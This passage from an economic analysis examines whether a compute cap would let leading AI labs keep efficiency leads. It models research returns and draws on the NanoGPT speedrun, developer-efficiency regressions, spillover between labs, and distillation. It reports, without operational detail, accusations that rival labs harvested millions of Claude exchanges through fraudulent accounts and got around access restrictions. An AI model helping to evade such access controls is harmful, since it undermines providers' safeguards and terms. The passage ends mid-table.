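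The lottery leaves out learning. A lab that studies its failed runs does better on the next ones, and these improvements accumulate from year to year. Over several years, the leader's advantage could therefore exceed sixfold if new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly.

### Whether scarcity makes followers more efficient

Some people expect a shortage of chips to make a lab more inventive. Epoch AI gives two reasons: a lab with little compute has to look for ways to save it, and a leader with very large training runs may avoid risky designs because a failed run would cost so much. Barnett adds that strict limits on compute could push researchers towards methods that take less compute to develop.

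A per-run cap weakens the second of Epoch AI's reasons, because it makes everyone's largest run the same size. A failed run at 10²⁴ FLOP uses a twenty-fifth of the example follower's yearly capacity and less than a thousandth of the leader's. The leader can therefore risk failed runs more often.

Barnett's list allows a rough test of the first reason, since five of its innovations came from DeepSeek, which export controls have kept short of advanced chips. If scarcity produced frugal research, those five should have taken little compute to develop. Four of them used between 8.6 × 10²² and 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, at least 30 times the median of the 27 innovations whose compute could be measured. The comparison is a little unfair because all five date from 2024, when everyone's experiments were large. But two innovations that Meta contributed that year used 6.6 × 10²² and 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, so DeepSeek's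 research looks about as compute-intensive as that of a much richer company. DeepSeek's methods may still save compute for whoever uses them, even if developing them took a lot.

Academic researchers do better on this test. Seven of the 36 innovations came from universities, and six of those used less than 10²¹ FLOP. One of the six is AdamW, an optimiser that took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to develop and was used to train both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers with very little compute have therefore found methods that the largest labs went on to use. All six low-compute innovations date from 2023 or earlier, though, and a published discovery doesn't give its finder much of a lead.

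The efficiency of finished models also doesn't support the scarcity claim. In the "Secret Sauce" regressions, every major developer got more performance from its compute than the baseline group of small developers. DeepSeek's advantage over that group was 2.3-fold, while Microsoft's was 60.5-fold even though Microsoft has plenty of chips. Microsoft's figure may partly reflect distillation. Developers of larger models tended to be less efficient, as the scarcity claim predicts, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

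Followers haven't been able to skip the experiments. A lab that copies what works should be able to spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax does spend a larger share than OpenAI, but Zhipu spends about the same, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

A follower might instead try to make up for missing chips with more or better researchers. Whitfill and Wu tested whether that works, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and they estimated how much labs responded by using more compute per researcher. In their first model, labs used about 2.6% more compute per researcher for each 1% rise in the relative price of researchers, which suggests that compute and researchers can easily replace each other. In their second model, which measures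 compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it buys, the response was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, additional researchers would achieve nothing without additional experiments.

The second result rests on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and, lacking anything better, assumed that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio varied. The OpenAI breakdown for 2024 suggests that experiments and other research cost about nine times as much as the final runs.

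If the first model is right, a follower with excellent researchers could make up for much of its shortage of chips at any cap. If the second is right, the follower needs enough near-cap experiments to keep its researchers productive, so the level of the cap becomes decisive. A small team could stay busy with twenty-five full-size runs a year, but not with one every four years.

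## Diminishing returns to research and the size of a lead

A lab with more chips and researchers can look for improvements faster, but each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. The lead it gains from the extra research depends on how quickly the difficulty rises. Economists developed an equation for this problem to explain productivity growth. Applied to two labs under a cap, it gives the size of the lead and the time the follower would need to close it.

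### An equation for research progress

Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995, and Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used a version of it in their 2020 paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Written for a lab's training efficiency A, it is

dA/dt = k × R^λ × A^(1−β).

R is the research input, such as the number of researchers or the amount of experiment compute, and k sets how productive that input is. λ sets how much a larger effort speeds up progress, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues used a model of the same form for experiment compute. If λ is 1, twice the research makes progress twice as fast. λ is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. If β is 0, improvements don't get harder to find, and a constant research effort raises efficiency by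 the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same effort adds a fixed amount each year, so the percentage gain shrinks.

The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research. As in that model, steady growth in research input eventually makes efficiency grow r times as fast as the input, so each doubling of cumulative research produces r doublings of efficiency. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys the ways to measure r.

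A per-run cap doesn't fix research input, but the simplest case is a lab whose input stays constant. Moving all the terms in A to one side gives

A^(β−1) dA = k × R^λ dt,

and integrating both sides from a starting efficiency A₀ gives

A^β = A₀^β + β × k × R^λ × t.

For large t the starting point hardly matters, and A grows in proportion to t^(1/β).

### Two labs that learn nothing from each other

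Suppose that a leader and a follower both train at the cap, have the same k, and keep their discoveries secret. The ratio of their efficiencies is

A(leader) / A(follower) = [(A₀(leader)^β + β k R(leader)^λ t) / (A₀(follower)^β + β k R(follower)^λ t)]^(1/β).

If the two labs do equal amounts of research, the terms in t are the same, and as they grow the ratio approaches one. For example, suppose λ and β are 1, the leader starts three times as efficient as the follower, and each lab gains half of the follower's starting efficiency every year. The leader's advantage falls from a factor of 3 to 1.7 after four years and 1.3 after ten. The follower stays four years behind, however, because it takes four years to reach the leader's starting efficiency and then improves at the same rate the leader did.

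If the labs do unequal amounts of research, the ratio approaches

(R(leader) / R(follower))^(λ/β) = (R(leader) / R(follower))^r.

A leader with ten times the follower's research input ends up about 3 times as efficient if r is 0.5, 10 times if r is 1 and 16 times if r is 1.2. Any head start on either side eventually stops affecting this ratio. The table shows two labs that start equally efficient, with λ and β again at 1 and the same tenfold difference in research input.

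| Years | Follower's efficiency | Leader's efficiency | Ratio | Years the follower needs to reach the leader's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 6 | 4.0 | 9 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 26 | 7.4 | 45 |
| 10 | 6 | 51 | 8.5 | 90 |
| 20 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 | 180 |

The ratio levels off while the delay keeps growing. If the labs start level, the delay after t years is t × [(R(leader)/R(follower))^λ − 1], which depends on λ but not on β. With a λ of 0.4, the delay in the table's last column would grow by about 1.5 years per year instead of nine.

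The result depends on three assumptions that might fail. If β were 0, the leader's advantage would grow exponentially. The labs may differ in skill as well as size. A leader whose research is twice as productive has twice the follower's long-run efficiency if β is 1, and four times if β is 0.5.

The other assumption is that R is a single quantity. A leader with ten times the chips but the same number of researchers does not have ten times the research input. If staff have two-thirds of the weight, as in Whitfill and colleagues' estimate for OpenAI, and chips have one-third, ten times the chips gives 10^(1/3), or about 2.2, times the input. With an r of 1, the lead is also 2.2 times. This calculation would understate the leader's advantage if researchers can achieve little without experiments, which the available data do not settle.

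If both labs increase their research inputs at the same rate, the leader's advantage still approaches (R(leader)/R(follower))^r, but the follower's delay settles at the time it needs to reach the leader's present level of research. For a tenfold difference in research, the delay is 1.7 years if inputs grow fourfold a year and 4.9 years if they grow 1.6-fold. The delay would therefore stabilise under a per-run cap that let research budgets keep growing, but it would lengthen every year under a wider limit that also froze those budgets, as in the table.

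The analysis so far assumes that people do the research, but if AI systems do it, a lab's research input depends on how good its models already are.

### Leaks between labs and limits on efficiency

Labs do learn from each other. One way to include this is to suppose that a share s of each lab's research also counts as research for the other. The ratio then approaches

[(R(leader) + s × R(follower)) / (R(follower) + s × R(leader))]^r.

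For a leader with ten times the follower's research input, this gives the following long-run leads.

| Share that reaches the other lab | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2× | 10× | 16× |
| 10% | 2.2× | 5.1× | 7.0× |
| 20% | 1.8× | 3.4× | 4.3× |
| 50% | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| All | 1× | 1× | 1× |

Even a small share of the leader's research matters a great deal to the follower, because a tenth of it equals all the research the follower does itself. When r is 1, reducing spillover from 20% to 10% raises the lead by half, so a lab's secrecy can matter about as much as its research budget. The formula overstates what the follower gains from spillover, because it assumes that the two labs discover different things, and a follower gains nothing from hearing about a method it has already found.

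Spillover can also be complete but slow. If every method reaches the follower after one year, the follower is never more than a year behind, and the factor by which the leader is ahead shrinks as progress slows. Ten years into the example in the first table, a one-year delay would put the leader ahead by a factor of only about 1.1.

The difference between these cases is large enough to observe. The two example fleets in the previous section differed by a factor of 50. If the labs worked in isolation, chips were the only input and r were 1, the larger lab would eventually have a 50-fold lead. Epoch AI puts the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models at four months, which would be worth a factor of about 2.2 in effective compute if efficiency grows tenfold a year. That gap also reflects differences in training compute and does not directly measure efficiency. Still, a gap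 this small is hard to reconcile with labs working in isolation, and how methods spread between labs may matter more than the exact value of r.

A ceiling on efficiency also eventually shrinks the lead. Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in the Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that r must fall to zero at the ceiling, where further research achieves nothing. Any ratio of inputs raised to the power of zero is one, so a lab with more research inputs would have no efficiency lead at that point.

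### Converting a lead into years

The formula T = ln R / ln g gives the length of a lead for any yearly rate of progress g. The table uses the 1.57-fold rate that Patel and Han measured at a fixed budget, the familiar threefold estimate, and Ho's best guess of tenfold for all training.

| Leader's advantage | 1.57× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.4 years | 1 year | 6 months |
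| 10× | 5.1 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 16× | 6.1 years | 2.5 years | 1.2 years |

A cap that slows progress can therefore lengthen a lead measured in years, even if the leader's efficiency advantage stays the same. If efficiency gains fell from threefold to 1.57-fold a year once runs stopped growing, a tenfold lead would last five years instead of two. A company trying to catch up would need to get the leader's methods sooner or put more into its own research.

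The formula assumes steady progress, so it understates the delay when progress is slowing. After five years in the first example, the leader is 7.4 times as efficient as the follower, whose efficiency is growing at 14% a year. At a constant 14%, the follower would need 15 years to reach the leader's present level, but in the model it needs 45 because its growth keeps slowing.

### What r might be for AI software

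The crudest estimate of r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. For AI, both rates are uncertain. Suppose a lab's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's has, and its compute grows fourfold. Treating each in turn as the only research input gives the following values.

| Efficiency gain per year | r if staff is the input | r if compute is the input |
|---|---|---|
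| 1.57× | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 3× | 2.3 | 0.79 |
| 10× | 4.9 | 1.7 |

The values of r fall on both sides of 1 because they depend on which rate of progress and which input one chooses. These choices affect the lead far more than they affect r. For a leader with ten times the follower's input, an r of 0.33 gives a twofold lead and an r of 1.7 gives a lead of about 46 times. The table also compares the whole field's efficiency with the inputs of one lab, OpenAI, which adds error if the field's inputs grow more slowly than OpenAI's.

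To get better estimates, Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to fields with longer records. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose volunteers have tested proposed changes in public since 2013. They measured efficiency by converting gains in playing strength into the increase in computing speed that would produce the same gains. About 99 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess players, count as a doubling. They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day. The fit gave a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83 (standard error 0.15).

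Chess is a narrow task, but its research input is measured by the number of experiments, and a lab with many chips could also run more experiments under a cap. With these values, a project that ran ten times as many experiments as its rival would end up 6.7 times as efficient. The rival's delay in reaching the same efficiency would grow by about 1.5 years every year. The β of 0.48 is several standard errors above zero, which supports the assumption that improvements get harder to find.

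For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured research input by counting the people who had written relevant papers, and combined these data with broad prior assumptions about the parameters.

| Field | r | Range | Long-run lead from ten times the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 | 6.7× |
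| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 12× |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 27× |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 38× |
| Logic solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 3,500× |

All the ranges except the one for chess are 90% intervals. Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, and logic solvers check whether a logical formula can be true. The 3,500-fold figure is a reason to distrust the method, not a forecast. It comes from a single assumption that efficiency doubled every two years, which Erdil and colleagues based on another paper's claim that algorithms had improved at least as fast as hardware.

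Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs can give a misleading estimate of r. In the chess data, Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and its testing 23%, which would give an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. Division works well if the inputs rise steadily and λ is large, but neither condition held for Stockfish. The figures for AI labs in the earlier table were calculated the same way, so they could also be too high.

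Returns to research are also hard to estimate when inputs and results rise together. From 1948 to 2014, US productivity grew 1.4% a year while Bloom and colleagues' measure of research grew 5.2%, and they estimated r at about 0.32. But the two series are so closely correlated that the 67 years of data give only about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent years would. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that research input had no effect on productivity. The same problem arises in AI, where staff, experiment compute, run sizes and efficiency have all grown at once. Labs also spend more on a line of research when it looks promising, so high spending may partly be a result of progress.

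Eth and Davidson start from the computer vision estimate, which they consider the closest to modern AI. They raise it because it leaves out post-training and improvements in what models can do, each of which they think might as much as double r. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 assuming the amount of hardware stays fixed. They want to know whether AI systems could speed up their own improvement without more chips, which requires an r above 1, but that threshold doesn't apply to a lead between two labs. If r is between 0.5 and 2, a lab that does ten times the research gets a lead of between 3 and 100 times.

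They give two reasons for the reduction. First, fewer chips mean fewer experiments, though labs might get around this by extrapolating from smaller runs, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Second, labs with fixed hardware couldn't move to larger runs and look for easy improvements there. Only the second reason applies to a per-run cap, which doesn't limit the number of chips.

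In Epoch AI's survey, Anson Ho describes two errors, with opposite effects, in published estimates of r for language models. Most of the estimates assume that efficiency triples each year. Ho believes it grows tenfold, and if so, the estimates are too low and simple division would roughly double them. But the estimates also credit researchers with gains that came from applying a few scale-dependent methods in ever larger training runs, so they could be much too high. Ho is unsure of the net effect.

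The second correction matters more for labs at a cap, because a cap would stop the gains that come from larger runs. The top row of the staff-and-compute table therefore fits their case better. In that row, r is between about 0.3 and 1, and ten times the research gives a lead of roughly two to nine times. The rate used in that row comes from runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, so r could be higher for some years under a cap near the frontier.

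### A public search at a fixed size

Labs keep most of their research private, but the NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest in training efficiency. Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a standard collection of web text as quickly as possible. They can change the model and the training method but not the text. The target comes from Andrej Karpathy's May 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. His training run took 45 minutes.

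| Date | Record | Speed-up since the start | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | – | Karpathy's version |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | 1.8× | A new optimiser, Muon |
| November 2024 | 5.0 minutes | 8.9× | A faster way to compute attention |
| January 2025 | 2.9 minutes | 15× | Smaller batches of text |
| About October 2025 | 2.3 minutes | 19× | Several unpublished methods |
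| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 31× | Many small changes |
| June 2026 | 1.29 minutes | 35× | Changes found by an AI system |

The dates and times up to January 2025 come from Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the contest's project page. The last record has weaker support because it comes from a post on X, collected in Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026), which reports that a system from the company Recursive cut the time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds.

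Progress slowed sharply after the first eight months. The record improved about 15-fold by January 2025 and then a little over twofold in the next 14 months, or about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold lead would last 3.6 years. METR (2026) classified all 77 records set by 36 contributors up to March 2026. The first 20 mostly applied techniques that other researchers had already published, and only one of them contained a new idea, Muon. A third of the later records contained a new idea. Of the total 31-fold gain, ideas taken directly from elsewhere account for a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas for 3.0 and new ones for 1.6.

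These figures suggest diminishing returns. The first 20 records improved the time by an average of 15% each, and the next 57 by an average of 1.3% each. If records were a fair measure of research, the later stretch would imply an r of about 0.55, since the total number of records nearly quadrupled while speed roughly doubled. But nobody knows how many failed attempts preceded each record, and a rising failure rate would make the true r lower. Contestants could also draw on years of earlier published research, and counting that would make r higher.

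The NanoGPT speedrun record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by about 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. One reader commented on the post that they had thought the contest was saturated. A plateau of several months is thus poor evidence that a field has reached its limit.

Recent attempts suggest how much compute later gains take. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) describes two weeks in which AI agents worked on a separate track where entrants may change only the optimiser and a few related settings. In about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 Nvidia H200 chip-hours, the agents cut the number of training steps by 2%, from 2,990, the best human result, to 2,930. A volunteer with one eight-chip machine would need more than two months to do as many runs. But volunteers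 made most of the earlier progress without that much hardware, and the Muon optimiser that came out of their work was later used to train two very large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

METR's list credits AI agents, alongside human co-authors, with four records. METR considered none of the four a deep idea. They looked much like other recent entries, though four are too few for a comparison. One came from noticing that the software had been ignoring a setting, an error human entrants had missed for months.

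The contest cannot show how a lead grows, because every entrant can start from the published code of the current record. Spillover is complete, so a contributor who finds something new keeps the advantage only until someone else builds on it.

The speedrun's small scale also limits what it shows about training at a cap. By the 6ND rule, the record from early 2025 used about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly two million times less than the lowest cap in the treaty proposals. Under a cap, labs would try to improve capability with a fixed amount of compute, whereas the speedrun reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Its fixed training text and loss target also exclude gains from better data and from any post-training.

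Some methods will not carry over to larger models either. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, by Hans Gundlach, the first author of the MIT experiments on scale dependence, finds that the contest's gains were similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger in the smaller model. None of the contest's methods clearly becomes more useful as models grow, unlike the switch to transformers, and some work only at one size. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, agrees that some are unlikely to scale. When he applied the methods of October 2024 to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training cost 2.5 times less than in Karpathy's version. The same methods had made the small model 3.4 to 3.8 times faster to train.

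Gundlach also estimates progress for models of this size since GPT-2 came out in 2019, rather than since the contest began. With model size and text held fixed, efficiency measured in FLOP rose about 1.6-fold a year. Patel and Han used a different method and found a similar rate of 1.57-fold, although their figure includes gains from better text. Adding rough estimates of the gains from better data and better use of it raises Gundlach's rate to about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold lead would last nearly three years.

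## How methods reach followers

Commercial labs reveal less than contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun do, but their methods still spread through papers, downloadable models and staff who change jobs. A rival can also work out a method itself once it knows the result is possible, or train its model on the outputs of a better one.

In his essay on labs with a tenth of the frontier's compute, Anson Ho of Epoch AI asks whether each route helps the poorer lab much more than the richer one. If both labs gain threefold from the same method, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. This test is too strict for research, though, because the leader has more to leak. In the growth model, when the leader does ten times the follower's research and r is 1, the long-run lead falls from tenfold to 3.4-fold if a fifth of each lab's research leaks to the other.

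### What labs share and what they keep

Matthias Mertens, Natalia Fischl-Lanzoni and Neil Thompson of MIT tried to separate the methods that everyone has from those that one developer keeps. For *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* they collected the training compute and MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For a model with score y and training compute C, they fitted

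ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + period + developer + model.

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, corrected for guessing. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute takes a model from 50% to about 69%. The period term has one value for each of three release periods and represents progress shared by all developers. Each of ten major developers also has its own term, and the model term accounts for the remaining variation. Dividing any of these terms by β and raising 10 to the power of the result converts it into a compute multiplier.

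Shared progress between the first and last periods was 7.5-fold, or about 3.4-fold a year, close to the familiar estimate of threefold a year. The developer terms give the 61-fold difference between developers, and the model terms give the 41-fold spread within developers.

Compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Its share was 77% for Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best model of the last. GPT-4.5 took about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute.

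The 80% to 90% figure describes how the best models became good while compute was growing. The analysis did not include a compute cap, so the figure can't predict what would happen under one. If two labs train with equal compute, the compute term in the regression cancels, and any difference between their models comes from the developer and model terms. The regression does give an idea of how much slower the field would have moved under a cap. Llama 2 70B scored 30.2% and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6%. Shared progress alone would have taken a model with Llama 2's compute to about 47%.

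The developer terms are the study's closest measure of an efficiency lead. The table converts them into compute multipliers, with a range of one standard error on either side.

| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61× | 50–76× |
| Microsoft | 60× | 47–78× |
| 01.AI | 23× | 14–36× |
| xAI | 13× | 1.5–118× |
| OpenAI | 10× | 1.4–79× |
| Anthropic | 9× | 1.3–60× |
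| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7× | 3.9–12× |
| Google | 6× | 3.5–11× |
| Meta | 5× | 2.1–11× |
| DeepSeek | 2.3× | 1.2–4.4× |

Developers behind the frontier have the largest measured advantage. OpenAI's methods look 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek's, which at equal compute would mean a score of about 63% where DeepSeek gets 50%, but the ranges for the two estimates overlap. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are the least certain because they rest on few models and because the study used outside guesses of compute for large closed models.

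The efficiency factors depend heavily on which models the regression includes. Across all 809 models, OpenAI is about 1.5 times as efficient as Alibaba. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, the same calculation gives a factor of 24. The estimate of shared progress is also fragile, because the regression places the entire 7.5-fold gain between the first and second periods and none between the second and third.

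MMLU-Pro consists of exam questions, so a developer that trains small models on textbook-like material will look efficient at everything if judged on that benchmark alone. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on the MATH Level 5 problems, shared progress rose to 11-fold and developers' own technology mattered somewhat more. The estimate for developers' own technology also includes the benefit of learning from a stronger teacher model, so part of the "secret sauce" may be distillation.

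The study assigns each developer one value for the whole two and a half years, which is its main limitation for judging how long a lead lasts. It can show that developers differed in efficiency, but not whether rivals were catching up with the efficient ones.

### Papers, open models and staff

Open models now mostly spread methods from followers to everyone else. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. DeepSeek has published its multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to compare tokens, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning procedure. OpenAI and Google can use these as easily as DeepSeek's Chinese rivals can. By Ho's test, this route doesn't favour followers, and a leader that publishes nothing can still use their methods.

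However, followers gain from sharing research with each other. Suppose ten followers each do a tenth as much research as the leader, never duplicate one another and share all their results openly, while the leader keeps its own private. Each follower can then draw on as much research as the leader does itself. The leader can read their results too, so it has twice as much to draw on as each follower, compared with ten times as much if nobody shared.

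Developers of open models publish the architecture and parameters but usually not how they chose and cleaned the training text. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Patel and Han found that better text contributed more than better training recipes at a fixed budget, so open releases may leave out the more valuable part.

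Labs may also be releasing fewer models, or releasing them later. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, describes a growing delay between announcing a model and publishing its parameters. Meta published Llama 2 the day it was announced, but took 96 days with Llama 3.1 and has since moved to a closed model, Muse Spark. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, tightened its licence terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. A stricter licence limits who may sell a model but doesn't stop rivals from studying it, so the delays matter more for the spread of methods.

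Some labs have moved against the trend toward closed models. OpenAI went back to open releases with gpt-oss in 2025, and Ho notes that Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success. About half of the 96 models that RedMonk tracks are open in some form. This evidence covers models, and there seems to be no comparable count of research papers, although OpenAI's silence about GPT-4's methods suggests that the leading labs stopped describing their best work some years ago.

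Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which ideas failed. Some have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral AI in France, while others have moved to rich labs, especially from universities. When someone leaves the leader for a follower, the follower gains their knowledge and the leader keeps it. By Ho's figures, a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Higher pay probably means that more people move towards the leader, but nobody seems to have measured the balance.

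### Rebuilding a result that someone else has reached

Knowing that a result is possible helps followers more than the leader almost by definition, since the leader already has it.

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a well-documented case. DeepMind revealed its performance about seven months before publishing the method, and at first gave only an outline of the architecture. A small academic team used the outline to build RoseTTAFold, which it published on 15 July 2021, the same day as DeepMind's paper. RoseTTAFold's average TM-score, a measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, was 80.3%, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Ho, who read these scores off a chart, estimates that RoseTTAFold used 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP and AlphaFold 2 about 3 × 10²¹. By these figures, the outline was enough for the team to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy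 with about half the compute, though Ho guesses that AlphaFold 2 was still more efficient.

Reasoning models spread faster. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) dates DeepSeek's R1 to January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1. Several other labs followed within months. Ho cites hearsay that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of the announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the delays were probably longer when measured from the day it had the method.

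The compute figures that made DeepSeek's R1 famous are easy to misread. Josephson reports that DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 builds, took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on the more powerful H100. Both figures cover only the final training run. They leave out salaries, the cost of preparing data, and the compute used for experiments and failed runs. Experiments and failed runs used most of the research compute at every developer with available figures. DeepSeek's figure would also leave out any compute that another company spent on a model whose outputs DeepSeek used.

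Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and guesses 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. Since Epoch AI gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3, turning it into R1 would have taken about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is seven times what the MIRI treaty draft would allow for further training of an existing model. Under such a rule, a follower could learn how reasoning models work and still be unable to turn its existing model into one this way.

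Ho points out that even a lab that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. A lower cap on training compute shortens this delay. The follower with 2,000 chips in the earlier example needs 14 days for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and five months for one of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Training on a better model's outputs

Distillation is the route that most clearly favours followers, because a leader has no better model than its own to learn from. In the original form of distillation, a smaller model learns to match the probabilities that a larger teacher model assigns to every possible next token. A rival that pays to use a closed model normally sees only the text the model produces, so it trains its own model on that text.

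DeepSeek distilled R1 into several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, using about 800,000 examples of some 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all. Ho compares the results on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
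| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Ho finds that distillation cut pre-training compute by several orders of magnitude on MATH but only several-fold on GPQA. He distrusts both results because they differ so much, and he looks for evidence across broader sets of tests. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of the recipe. OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. Ho's estimate of a several-fold saving therefore rests on comparisons that measure different things.

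The largest known attempt to distill a competitor's models came to light in February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* reports that Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee and, according to Just Security, said that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

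These are accusations by competitors, and Anthropic describes distillation as a legitimate and widely used method when labs apply it to their own models. If each exchange contained 10,000 tokens, as Ho assumes, MiniMax could have gathered over 100 billion tokens, many times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. DeepSeek's share would be only 1.5 billion, which could have helped with particular skills but is hardly enough to explain its models as a whole.

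Evidence from the models themselves is indirect. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government testing bodies, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well behind the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. The Decoder took this as support for the claim that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models. A model distilled from one with restrictions on hacking could well be weak at cyber tasks, but so could one whose developer hadn't trained for them. *On Kimi K3*, a newsletter essay, gives distillation as part of the explanation and the model's size, 2.8 trillion parameters, as much of the rest.

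A cap on training compute would hardly restrain distillation. By the 6ND rule, one pass over 100 billion tokens with a model of 100 billion active parameters takes 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is below even the treaty draft's limit on further training, which R1's reinforcement learning would have exceeded. Under that limit, distillation would remain one of the less compute-intensive ways for a follower to improve a finished model.

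The leader has more control over this route than a regulator does. It can withhold its best model, offer it only to chosen customers, or show the answers and hide the reasoning. By contrast, R1's was the first consumer chatbot to show its full chain of thought, which gave anyone material to train on. But the leader loses sales when it withholds a model. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that the US government's unpredictable decisions about access to the newest American models are already encouraging customers to use Chinese ones.

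Distillation also passes on abilities without the method that produced them. Ho cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that strong reasoning across many kinds of task still takes large-scale reinforcement learning, which a follower has to run itself. A lab that only distils has to repeat the process with each new model.

### How far open models trail

The lag of open models depends on all these routes and on differences in compute. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best model available was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. If the open model has to score strictly higher than the older closed one, the average rises to six months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

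Others have made their own estimates. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's measurements of task length. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka counted the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested a single model on a suite of benchmarks. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, looked only at cyber tasks.

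| Count | Model or period | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023–October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
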